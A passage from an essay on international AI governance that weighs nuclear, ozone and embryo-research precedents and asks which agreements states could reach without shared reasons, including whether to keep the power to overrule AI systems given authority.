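In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. They wrote mainly about researchers who disagreed over whether to focus on AI's present harms or its long-term dangers, but could still work together on policies both groups wanted. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about losing control of AI might both want independent audits. The idea also suits governments, but these researchers weren't military rivals who could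 gain an advantage by breaking an agreement.

### How far the old cases apply

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developed mainly by private companies, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match, because the differences show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the nuclear cases, but it doesn't justify copying the inspection system, which tracks uranium and plutonium. An AI model is a file that a thief can copy without leaving anything missing for inspectors to notice.

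The ozone comparison is weaker on substitutes, because companies could replace CFCs with chemicals that did the same job, but a less capable model can't replace a more capable one if customers and armies want capability. Chesterman contrasts ozone with climate change, where governments have struggled to act even though the science is fairly clear and the crisis is slow. He argues that AI combines a fast-moving problem with no consensus at all. His contrast slightly understates the uncertainty about ozone in 1987, but governments then had a better idea of what they were limiting than they do with AI.

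The 14-day embryo rule is a poor precedent for a compute threshold, because the same 10²⁶ operations produce a more capable model each year. Companies are already training models near any compute limit that would matter, whereas for decades no laboratory could grow an embryo to day 14. A better precedent from biology may be the commission whose members agreed about particular studies but not about the reasons for their judgments. Evaluators could similarly judge AI models one at a time by what each can do, though two rival governments would have to accept their verdicts.

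### Agreements that can leave out the reasons

Governments could probably agree without a common worldview to warn each other about accidents that cross borders, protect dangerous models from theft and install safeguards against biological weapons, because each has its own reasons to want these results. They could also promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, although they could not easily check each other's software. Limits on training AI models are harder to agree on because they would require intrusive inspections and frequent revision, and would affect military power. Even there, the main things missing are ways to check promises and reasons to keep them.

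A shared worldview might be necessary if governments wanted to hand authority to AI systems. Suppose two countries let an AI system divide a river's water between them, under a treaty that requires the division to be "fair". Diplomats can agree to that word while meaning different things by it, then argue about it during the next drought. The system would have to divide the water using whatever idea of fairness its developers had given it. The countries would therefore have to agree on much more in advance, or keep the power to overrule the system.

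If either country can take back its authority, the arrangement can still be an ordinary bargain that each keeps as long as it benefits. If neither can, a country that dislikes the results cannot later retaliate or renegotiate. It would have to trust the system's values, and those of the people who chose them, much more than states have trusted each other in any arms treaty.

Forbidding such a transfer requires less agreement, because governments could sign the same ban for different reasons. A religious government might think that only people should make certain decisions, a communist party might refuse to give up power, and a democracy might insist that voters can remove whoever governs them.
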